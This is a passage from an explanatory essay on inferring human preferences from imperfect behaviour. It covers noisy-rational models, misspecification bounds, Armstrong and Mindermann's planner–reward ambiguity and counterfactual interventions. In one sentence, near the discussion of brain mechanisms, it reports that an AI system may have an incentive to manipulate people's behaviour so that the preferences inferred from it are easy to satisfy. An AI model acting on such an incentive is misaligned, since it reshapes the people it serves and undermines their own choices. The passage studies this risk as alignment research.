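One assumption is that the data would single out one reward function if the observer had the right model. The other is *strong log-concavity*, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. The bound follows because the true θ must fit the data almost as well as the inferred one, and if the fit drops steeply on either side of its peak, the true θ must be near the peak.

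Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. In a small grid example from Hong and colleagues, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up then supports both low and high values of θ, so the likelihood has two peaks and the observer may settle on the wrong one.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be loose. For the softmax with two options and β = 1, $2/c$ is about 10 if the reward gap is at most 1, but about 300 if the gap can reach 5. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, their formula allows a divergence of up to 3.6, five times the divergence from modelling a perfectly consistent person as someone who chooses by coin toss. The real divergence may be far smaller.

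The experiments are more encouraging than these figures, because in every one, small errors in the human model led to only small errors in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant reward of 3 behind dangerous squares. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The experiments also used the game Lunar Lander, in which the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from how someone flew.

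In one test with real people, ten players tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the observer a human model that mixed this policy with near-perfect play. The more of the human policy they mixed in, the more accurately the observer located the landing pad. This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't suddenly collapse as the mix changes from a bad model to a perfect one. But each increase in the human policy's share moved the model directly towards the right answer, whereas researchers who improve a human model may fix one bias and leave another untouched. The observer also had to infer only one number, the pad's position.

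### Why the results are compatible

The tea drinker example is consistent with both analyses. The divergence between her real choices and the observer's model is 0.0002. If the reward gap can't exceed 1, Hong and colleagues' bound limits the squared error to 0.002, and the actual squared error is 0.0016. The inferred reward is therefore very close to the true one, but it still reverses the ranking, which Skalse and Abate warn can happen.

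The two teams also seek different guarantees. Skalse and Abate want the inferred reward to be good enough whatever the true reward function is. Hong and colleagues average over the data the person would produce under her actual reward function, and assume away cases where several reward functions fit equally well. Skalse and Abate criticise them for this, for measuring the distance between parameters, and for leaving open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They measured this distance because some new environments would amplify even a small reward error, so they couldn't bound how badly a system would perform without knowing the environment.

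Which analysis is more useful depends on the task. When the reward has one or two unknown numbers with a plain meaning, such as the position of a landing pad, a small error in those numbers usually has only a small effect. We can't assume this for a reward function that covers much of someone's life. Skalse and Abate's requirement may be too strict, since it counts failures on reward functions that nobody has. They suggest that if the true reward function probably belongs to a restricted class, such as functions that reward only a few events, robustness within that class may be enough.

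### Biases that reveal more

Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational person, if the observer models the bias correctly.

Their driving simulation shows how. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so the observer learns nothing about how much she cares. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swings off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges. With four possible reward functions, guessing gives the true one a probability of 25%. After watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the observer still gave it about 25% on average. When drivers planned three steps ahead, this rose to about 50%. (These are geometric means.)

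Ordinary noise can help for the same reason. Someone who never errs picks chocolate over vanilla every time, whether she prefers it by 1 or by 2. Someone with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if she prefers it by 1 and 88% if she prefers it by 2, so an observer with enough data can tell the two preferences apart. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an observer can infer a noisy person's reward completely from her behaviour but can learn nothing about a perfectly rational person's reward from hers.

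They also simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect choice in 20 small random problems. With enough behaviour to observe, every kind had at least one setting that was more informative about the reward than perfect rationality, except one based on *prospect theory*, which gives losses more weight than gains.

The observer needs a precise model of the bias to benefit in this way, but a rough one still helps. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed the noisy-optimal model. This was true even when a person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the observer thought she discounted the future too steeply, a different form of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people.

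### Overestimating β

In many applications, researchers keep the noisy-optimal model and only have to choose β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low.

Suppose the observer knows that the rewards of options A and B differ by 1, but not which is higher. A is better, but the person picks B by mistake. This choice multiplies the observer's odds that B is better by $e^{\beta}$, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5.

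If she chooses five times and her real β is 1, she has about a one in eight chance of picking B at least three times. When she does, an observer who uses the correct β favours B, usually by 2.7 to 1, while one who assumes β = 5 favours B by at least 148 to 1. The opposite error is milder. If her real β is 5, she will probably pick A all five times, and an observer who assumes β = 1 still correctly favours A by 148 to 1, though with less confidence than it should have.

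Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β leaves the whole ranking intact is compatible with this, because it assumes unlimited data and Ghosal and colleagues' observer had only five pieces of feedback. With enough choices, a wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred reward, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms this for IRL that chooses which demonstrations to ask for. The ranking stays intact only if β is the same everywhere. If someone is more careful with money than with food, an AI system that assumes one β for both will weigh them against each other incorrectly.

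Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β from a calibration task, in which the experimenter tells people what to aim for and sees how reliably they manage it. In simulations, this helped even when people had some systematic biases, including short-sightedness. It didn't help when people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. An observer with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. In a study of seven people, a fitted β improved inferences from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was very small, but it supports using a separate β for each kind of feedback.

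The observer can also use β to decide whether to ask for demonstrations or comparisons. In the simulations, the observer learned more from demonstrations if the person was reliable and more from comparisons if she was not. A demonstrator can do almost anything, and much of what an unreliable one does reveals little about her goals, whereas a comparison restricts her to two options the observer chose to be informative.

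### Ruling out rewards without modelling the noise

Research in 2026 has tried to rely less on the noisy-optimal model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes weaker assumptions than noisy optimality about people who are still learning. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't assign probabilities to people's actions at all. For each demonstrator, someone declares a limit ε on how far her policy falls short of the best one. The observer then keeps every reward function $R$ for which

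$$\max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\pi$ is her policy and $V_R$ is the average total reward that a policy earns, scaled so that the limits are comparable. The reward functions that remain for all the demonstrators form the *feasible reward set*. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the right one even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that their strengths together cover the task. In one experiment, 20 simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each knew only one of them. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, with 0 as the ideal. This shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55. That method gives more reward to what people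 do more often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past each shortcut.

Another experiment tested the same idea with a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned scores favoured a fully correct answer over one with at most one error 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. Scoring every answer the same would have given 50%.

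A constant reward still fits every demonstrator, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. Kim and colleagues pick the one that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse. Their method also requires the declared limits to be true. If the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance. But checking whether a system serves people well requires some other source of information about what those people want.

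If the smoker's reward is 1 higher for abstaining than for smoking, but he smokes every time, he loses 1 per occasion. An observer that assumes he loses at most 0.1 per occasion immediately rules out his true preference. One that allows a loss of 1 still considers both that he wants to smoke and that he would rather abstain, and seeing him smoke 10,000 more cigarettes won't make it any more confident that he wants to smoke.

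## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

An observer can't learn whether a smoker wants to smoke by watching them smoke ten thousand more cigarettes, but a more varied record of behaviour might help. Paul Christiano's *easy goal inference problem* gives the observer unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called the problem easy because it removes practical obstacles such as small samples and slow computers, but he still considered it wide open.

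The table covers situations that will never arise, and it includes everything the person would say. The observer can look up what the smoker would say if a doctor asked whether he wanted to quit, and what he would say if a friend asked him outside a pub. If the answers differ, the table does not show whether either is sincere, because it records only what he would do.

Christiano thinks the hard part is still the error model, the account of which actions are mistakes. Every error model that fits the table of behaviour predicts equally well. Christiano also doubts that describing how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour in full. Asking what evolution shaped the brain to optimise doesn't help, because the answer is probably reproductive success, which few people want an assistant to maximise for them.

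The observer could also look up what the person would conclude after thinking for a year with all the relevant facts. This may be the best use of the table, but it assumes that long thought removes mistakes, and a year spent thinking about a grudge can make the grudge worse.

### Three explanations for eating cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a formal argument for a similar conclusion. They first assume that a person consists of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which together produce her policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all her rationality, along with her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An observer who knows her policy perfectly looks for *compatible* pairs, meaning pairs of a planner and a reward function that would produce that policy.

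Suppose a woman eats cake whenever someone offers her a slice. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | Eating cake is worth 1 and declining it 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational cake hater | Eating cake is worth −1 and declining it 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Someone who acts by rote | Everything is worth 0 | Eats cake whatever the rewards are |

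The same construction works for everything she does in her life. If whatever she would do in each situation has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, a planner that chooses the action with the highest reward will reproduce her behaviour exactly. The second pair swaps the rewards' signs and has the planner choose the lowest reward, and the third uses a planner that ignores rewards. None of these pairs resembles the explanation a friend might give, that she likes cake, would rather lose weight, and can't resist cake when it is in front of her. The pairs do predict different behaviour if someone changes the planner, as the next section discusses.

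Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. It can rule out a planner, such as one that refuses all food, but it can't rule out any planner that could produce the policy under some reward function.

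The observer's conclusion about whether the woman likes cake depends on how likely she is to be rational, which the observer has to assume. Suppose she either loves or hates cake, with even odds, and the observer considers four planners: rational, anti-rational, always eat and always decline. If all four are equally likely, she has a 50% chance of eating the cake whether she loves it or hates it, so the observer learns nothing from watching her eat it. If the observer instead gives the rational planner 90% and splits the rest equally, a cake lover has a 93% chance of eating and a cake hater 7%. Seeing her eat one slice then raises the odds that she loves cake to 14 to 1. Seeing her eat a second adds nothing, because every planner that explains the first slice also explains the second.

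People may not contain anything like a reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how researchers usually define human values, a notoriously imprecise term, as preferences. A commenter on a post by Armstrong objected that if a person isn't made of a planner and a reward function, no such pair is the true one, and some are merely more useful than others. This may well be right, but it makes the observer's task harder, because the observer then needs a standard of usefulness, which the behaviour doesn't provide either.

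### Ambiguity when the planner is known

This is a different problem from the ordinary ambiguity of IRL. Armstrong and Mindermann take two kinds of ambiguity from a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh and add a third:

| Kind of ambiguity | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Measuring the commuter's time in hours instead of minutes | Nothing needs to, since her preferences are the same |
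| Experimental | A reward of −26 for the motorway every day, or −20 on good days and −50 on bad ones | Watching her in other environments, such as during roadworks |
| Unknown planner | The three explanations for eating cake | Assumptions about the planner or the reward |

The first two arise even when the observer knows exactly how the person turns rewards into choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if a person chooses by a known version of the softmax in a known environment, their behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping, and more data of the same kind won't narrow it further. Shaping can move the reward for eating cake from the first bite to the last, but it can't turn a liking for cake into a dislike.

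Observing a person in more environments would help with the experimental kind of ambiguity. If the planner is unknown, though, the extra observations may not help at all, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour in the new environments too. For example, an anti-rational cake hater, who acts to minimise reward, will choose cake over fruit, cross town for it and pay extra for a second slice, just as a rational cake lover would.

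*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a cautious way to act when feedback fits several reward functions. The system chooses whatever has the best worst-case performance across them. This is sensible when those reward functions broadly agree. But if the observer allows every planner, every reward function fits, and the method can achieve very little.

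### How badly a system could do

The *regret* of a policy is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy for the same reward function. Suppose an AI system has to decide whether to serve the woman cake, and each option has a reward between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs if the system serves cake when cake is worth −1 and no cake is worth 1. Deciding by coin toss limits the regret to 1. Any other probability of serving cake has a higher worst-case regret, because the option the system chooses more often could be worth −1 and the other 1.

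Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that this holds generally. If every reward function is possible, any policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret. The reason is that for every candidate $R$, the opposite function $-R$ is also a candidate. Writing $V_R^\pi$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$,

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, R) + \text{Regret}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}.$$

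The policy's value under $-R$ is the negative of its value under $R$, so its two regrets always add up to the difference in value under $R$ between the best and worst policies. At least one of the regrets must be half that difference or more.

Everitt and colleagues studied systems that observe a corrupted version of their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a biased person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the best behaviour, so the bound applies to their case too. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper, thought this step added little and advised them to emphasise their result on simplicity. The bound describes only the worst case. A system that assumed the woman was fairly rational would serve her cake, and most people would expect that to go well.

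### Preferring the shortest explanation

Results of this kind, which computer scientists call *no-free-lunch theorems*, are common and usually harmless. Without assumptions, nobody can say which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8, because infinitely many rules fit. People avoid the problem by preferring simple rules, a principle called Occam's razor. The formal version measures a rule's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and halves the rule's probability for each extra bit.

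One might expect the same principle to reject an anti-rational cake hater as needlessly elaborate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, in four steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. A compatible pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Each of the three odd pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. The rote pair needs only the instruction to ignore rewards and follow the policy. The rational pair needs a reward of 1 for following the policy and an instruction to take the highest reward. The anti-rational pair is the same with two minus signs.
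3. The odd pairs are therefore about as short as any compatible pair can be.
4. Take any compatible pair, including the one that a sensible friend would endorse. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length.

By the fourth step, simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Simplicity favours the odd pairs over the sensible one only if the sensible pair is clearly longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture.

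| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A person is a planner and a reward function | Modelling assumption |
| Any reward function fits any policy with some planner | Proved |
| Any policy risks half of the largest regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The odd pairs are among the shortest | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| Reversing a pair barely changes its length | Proved for the same languages |
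| The sensible pair is clearly longer than the shortest | Conjecture |

They offer three arguments for the conjecture. First, a sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in every situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, it has to include answers to questions on which people disagree. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles where common answers conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. People differed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and haven't found one.

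### Is the sensible pair really longer?

These arguments leave a gap, because a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Perhaps people do pursue wants through a biased planner, and the shortest program for someone's behaviour runs that planner on those wants. The rote pair would then have to contain the sensible pair to produce the policy, which would make it slightly longer.

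Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the sensible pair specifies which actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which the policy does not. The pair can be as short as the policy only if some short procedure extracts this information from the policy. Nobody has found such a procedure, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has a complete policy or a short program for a person either. The shortest program for a person would also probably have many interacting parts, and someone would then have to decide which parts were wants and which interfered with them.

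Another objection is that the argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to physics. One can describe the universe by saying that it began empty and that its only law is that everything that happens, happens, and physicists ignore such theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why they can: if two theories will always make the same predictions, a physicist can use either one. The choice does matter for an AI system that acts on an inferred reward function, because the theory that a person loves cake and the theory that they hate it predict the same behaviour but call for opposite help.

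The results also depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest reward, have short programs. How short is a matter of judgement, and deciding which languages are reasonable is an old unsolved problem. A language with built-in words for temptation, habit and regret might make the sensible pair quite short, but its designer would have supplied much of the answer by choosing those words.

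Even a few bits can matter, since if reversing a pair adds 20 bits, a simplicity prior favours the original by about a million to one. The NIPS reviewer complained that the draft gave no upper limit on such constants, but still expected the central claim to hold. In practice either pair could be the simpler one, because a programmer can write the same chess program to seek high scores or to avoid high penalties. The prior might therefore strongly favour one pair because of notation, not because of anything about the person.

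Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, cautioned in an introductory note to Armstrong's post that the proof concerns Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine-learning engineers use to keep their models simple. He still thinks the proof suggests that those methods would fail too.

### Ruling out strange planners

The obvious response to the cake hater is to forbid anti-rational planners. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich with it. An anti-rational pair implies that he wanted to stab himself, and a rote pair implies that he had no preference between stabbing himself and making the sandwich. He thought this was reason enough to discard both pairs.

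Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular pair is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But he expected a great many pairs to be simpler than the sensible one, and argued that by the time an observer had excluded them all, they would have specified the sensible pair by hand.

The sandwich test also fails to rule out the fully rational pair, which is the one most likely to mislead a real system. Developers are much more likely to build an assistant that concludes the smoker wants every cigarette than one that concludes people want the opposite of what they choose. Requiring the planner to be good at getting rewards makes this problem worse, because the best possible planner never makes mistakes.

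Other restrictions on complexity don't solve the problem. Limiting the length of the planner alone favours the rational and anti-rational pairs, whose planners are very short, and limiting the length of the reward function favours the rote pair. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and reward function should have similar lengths. A contrived pair can meet this requirement by explaining behaviour differently in different situations, so that the woman eats cake by rote on weekdays and because she loves it at weekends. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the rote pair either, since following a policy by rote takes about as long as computing the policy.

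Restricting the planner works if the restriction is true. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes a *no-regret* learner, someone whose average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero over time. When she faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer can predict that her latest action is the best one. The observer's total loss from acting on these predictions is at most slightly more than her own.

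Under this assumption, the observer can learn the best action and little else. The paper proves that no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the rewards, because a person who has settled on cake no longer shows how she would rank fruit against cheese. If she instead converges to the noisy-optimal model with a known β, and the observer knows the sum of the rewards, the observer can recover each reward by counting her choices. Each assumption about the planner lets the observer infer more, but it can also mislead the observer if it is false. For example, an observer who assumes the smoker is a no-regret learner will conclude, after seeing him smoke enough cigarettes, that smoking is best for him.

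### Looking inside the brain

A person's policy does not include how they arrive at their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate what knowing this reasoning might add. Alice's hand loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

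Two short programs could produce Alice's decision. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is below half. Anyone who reads the code can tell whether Alice wants to win or lose, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. Brains don't have named variables, so a neuroscientist has to work out what a signal represents from what the person sees, does and says. Interpreting those words and actions requires assumptions about the person.

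Some evidence suggests that brains contain the right sort of structure. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) cites a large body of neuroscience suggesting that people compute expected values in a common currency. If they do, that is good evidence against the rote explanation. This evidence is less useful in the smoker's case. A strong value signal for cigarettes would help explain why he smokes, but he and his doctor already know that something in him drives him to smoke. They want to know whether to count this drive as a goal or an obstacle.

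Armstrong gives an example in which even a complete description of an agent's mechanism does not separate its goals from its mistakes. A simple agent can press button 0 or button 1. It starts with button 0 and switches to the other button whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. The agent's program is the same whether pressing X is like brain surgery that forces the agent to act against its wishes, like freeing it from social obligations, or like changing which button gives it pleasure.

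The same question arises when an advertisement makes someone buy a product, since it may have informed or manipulated her. The difference matters for an AI system that can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system which assigns even a small probability to the wrong interpretation may have an incentive to change people's behaviour so that the preferences inferred from it are easy to satisfy.

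Still, evidence from the brain probably helps more than Armstrong allows in his post. He counts a person's brain wiring among the things the observer knows, then argues that nothing is left to learn once the observer knows her policy. But two people with the same policy can have different wiring, as the two poker programs show. Wiring would be especially informative about someone whose desires never affect her behaviour, perhaps because she suppresses them. The observer would need assumptions to interpret the wiring, but these might be weaker and easier to check than those needed to interpret behaviour alone.

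### How people read each other

People routinely infer each other's goals, and they are often right. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem that behaviour is compatible with any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. If people agree about what others want, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, people usually dislike pain, and someone who pays for help to stop doing something probably wants to stop.

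De Font-Reaulx describes in detail one such assumption, that people value many things because they expect them to lead to other things they value. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine, which she believes will cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and avoiding flu is worth 100 to her. The vaccine is then worth 6 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. An observer who knows her beliefs can infer from the vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, then predict other things she would want for the same reason, including some she has never thought about. An observer using ordinary IRL might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

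This explains how people can predict so much from so little, and it may help AI systems do the same. But it assumes that Miriam acts sensibly on her beliefs, which is itself a normative assumption, so this approach can't replace one. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who smokes because he wrongly believes it hardly affects his health.

It is less clear where people's shared assumptions come from. The theorem shows that they can't come from behaviour interpreted without any assumptions, but not whether they come from evolution, upbringing or introspection. Perhaps people use themselves as a model for others, who are built in much the same way. This would explain why they do well with scorpions and worse with strangers from distant cultures. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for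 the same behaviour.

Agreement also doesn't prove the assumptions are correct. If everyone underestimates how much habit drives behaviour, everyone will agree that the cake eater loves cake. This may not matter for most practical purposes, because programmers who share their users' assumptions can build those assumptions into a system and usually get acceptable results.

Programmers may build their own views about what counts as a mistake into a system without noticing. Suppose a company trains a classifier to remove clickbait, which is roughly anything people click on but wouldn't really want to see. The logs show what people clicked on but not whether they wanted to see it, so the programmers label examples using their own judgement. A team that thought celebrity gossip was harmless fun would label the same clicks differently and remove different posts.

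Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of normative assumptions will be enough and that the rest can be learned from data. They point to early work that learns a planner from data, starting from the noisy-optimal model, which a later section covers. No one knows how small the set of assumptions can be. People's judgements of their own mistakes are an obvious source for them, but those judgements can change with the order of the questions.

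## Counterfactual interventions on the human model

When people call an action a mistake, they usually mean that the person would have acted differently if she had known some fact, thought longer or paid more attention. An observer can make this idea precise by changing one part of the human model, holding the rest fixed, and working out what the person would then do. Such interventions can be used to define what an AI system should do for someone who makes mistakes, and to test whether a model of her is right.

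### The parts of the model

The method comes from the study of cause and effect. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use the standard definition of a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables, each a fixed function of some of the others and of hidden influences. An *intervention* replaces one variable's function with a chosen value and leaves the other functions as they were. They use this to describe AI agents, but a person's choice fits the same form:

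$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \big[\beta\, Q_h(a'; R, b) + u_{a'}\big].$$

Here $R$ is her reward function, $b$ her beliefs about the world, $h$ her planning horizon (the number of steps she looks ahead) and $u_{a'}$ the noise attached to option $a'$. She works out the value $Q_h$ of each option from $R$, $b$ and $h$, adds the noise, and takes the option with the highest total. With Gumbel noise, her choices follow the noisy-optimal model. The planner is everything in the formula except $R$.

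Suppose the commuter takes the back road because she wrongly believes the motorway is shut. The four main interventions answer different questions about her:

| Intervention | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the noise | What would she do if she never slipped? | Take the back road, because she would still think the motorway was shut |
| Correct the beliefs | What would she do if she knew the facts? | Take the motorway |
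| Lengthen the horizon | What would she do if she looked further ahead? | Take the back road, because foresight wouldn't tell her the motorway was open |
| Change the reward | What would she do if she loved fast driving? | Take the back road, because nobody can drive fast on a shut motorway |

Only correcting her beliefs changes her route, so the false belief is what made the detour a mistake.

Changing one part at a time can mislead when two errors cancel out. Suppose someone's kitchen clock runs ten minutes fast without her knowing, and she habitually leaves ten minutes later than she means to. She catches her train every day. If an assistant corrects her belief about the time but doesn't change the habit, she will miss the train.

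### Interventions on a real person

Experimenters can run rough versions of some of these interventions. Telling the commuter that the motorway is open should correct her belief. Higher payments raise the stakes, and more time to think may reduce calculation errors. When Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers, preference reversals became more common, which is good evidence that the reversals didn't come from a lack of effort.

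Real interventions rarely change only one part of the model. If the commuter hears on the radio that the motorway has reopened, she may also expect everyone else to take it. Higher stakes can make people concentrate harder, but can also make them nervous. An experimenter can change how many choices a person has left, as in the Horizon Task, but this changes the person's situation, not how far ahead they think.

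Other interventions are possible only in the model. For example, nobody can observe how the commuter would act with no noise, no biases and an unlimited horizon.

This limits what interventions can do about an unknown planner. A complete policy says what a person would do after anything she might see or hear, so it already includes her response to news, payments and extra time. Any two planner–reward pairs that produce the same policy therefore agree about all of these. They can disagree only about interventions that exist in the model alone. (Brain stimulation is a partial exception, because a policy describes how she responds to what she observes, not what she would do if someone altered her brain.)

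### Making the cake hater rational

The woman who always eats cake shows how sharply such pairs can disagree. Three explanations fit everything she does, but they give different answers once the observer changes the planner or the reward:

| | What she does now | If her planner became rational | If cake's reward became −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | Eats | Eats | Declines |
| Anti-rational cake hater | Eats | Declines | Eats |
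| Someone who acts by rote | Eats | Has no preference | Eats |

Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner $p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The cake hater has a reversed planner and a reversed reward function, which cancel out, so she eats the cake. If her planner were made rational, her reward function would still be reversed, and she would refuse the cake.

An AI system that aims to do what the woman would choose without her errors would therefore serve cake under one explanation and withhold it under another. The intervention clearly defines "mistake", but the system still has to know which pair is right, and it can't find out by experiment. It could offer to pay her to decline cake, but all three pairs match her complete behaviour, so they all predict the same response to the offer.

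The approach works better when the observer has good reason to trust its model of the error. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) removes noise in a similar way for robots that learn from imperfect teachers. Someone demonstrates air hockey to a robot arm but sometimes misses the puck. The method can replace each demonstrated action with an alternative the teacher might have meant, and it looks for replacements that give the demonstrations as a whole a simple, consistent explanation. The robot learns to hit the puck every time. The method suits scattered errors. If the teacher always swung late, swinging late would also be simple and consistent, and the robot would presumably learn to swing late too.

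### Telling her that the café is closed

Interventions that an experimenter can carry out are more useful for testing a model than for defining a mistake. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred reward function by how well it predicts behaviour in many altered situations, not just in ones like those that produced the data.

A woman walks to a café that has already closed. One model of her includes a belief that the café is open. In this model, coffee is worth 3 to her, the walk is worth −1 and staying at home is worth 0. She therefore expects going to be worth 2, and at β = 1 she goes 88% of the time. In another model, she knows everything, including that the café is closed, so the walk itself must be worth 2 to her. She again goes 88% of the time, so more observations of this kind could not distinguish the two models.

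Now someone tells her that the café is closed. In the model with beliefs, going is worth −1, and the chance that she goes falls to 27%. In the model where she knows everything, she already knew this, so the chance stays at 88%. If she stays at home, the odds shift by about 6 to 1 in favour of the model with beliefs. An observer could make the other model fit afterwards by adding a dislike of walking after bad news, but that model would not have predicted the effect.

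Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They give three possible reasons, and two simple interventions would distinguish them:

| Why she takes it | If someone convinces her that it doesn't work | If someone labels her pills clearly |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks it works | Stops | Carries on |
| She picks up the wrong pill | Carries on | Stops |
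| She wants the side-effects | Carries on | Carries on |

Altered situations also reveal when a model predicts correctly for the wrong reasons. In another of Steinhardt's examples, people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the shop's data doesn't record the temperature. A model fitted to this data may attribute the preference to something that correlates with warm weather, or may assign the drinks more similar values so that noise can explain the choices. If it has learned that people want cold drinks in July, it will predict well in London but badly in Sydney, where July is in winter.

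More data from the same setting does not fix such errors. Steinhardt compares them to fitting a straight line to a curve. The best line through $y = x^2$ has a slope of 1 if the data lie between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they lie between 2 and 3. The curve has no single slope, so neither is the true one. The same problem arises when an observer infers one attitude to saving from employees with one pension default, and a different attitude from similar employees with another.

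A commenter on Steinhardt's post doubted that counterfactuals can get around misspecification, since a counterfactual prediction also depends on having the right model. This is correct for situations that nobody observes, but when someone runs the experiment, the result can show that the model is wrong. Steinhardt acknowledges that it's unclear how to train a system to predict well in counterfactual situations, because researchers usually have no data from them.

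He also claims that any aspect of a utility function that could lead to a specific action in some counterfactual world would have to match reality. This claim is too strong if the planner is unknown, because the model of an anti-rational cake hater fits the behaviour in every test. The test is useful for choosing among plausible models, such as the two models of the woman and the café, after the observer has ruled out the strange ones on other grounds.

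### Would she still have chosen B?

Noise creates a further ambiguity, even when the observer knows the reward function and β. Suppose option A is worth 1, option B is worth 0, β = 1, and the person chose B. It is ambiguous whether she would still have chosen B if A had been worth 2.

In the causal formula, she chooses B when the noise favours B by more than the gap in value. This happens 27% of the time with a gap of 1 and 12% with a gap of 2. The observer saw her choose B with a gap of 1, so the noise favoured B by more than 1. If the noise would have been the same with a gap of 2, the chance that she would still have chosen B is 0.12/0.27, or 0.44. If she would have drawn new noise, her actual choice carries no information about it, and the chance is 0.12.

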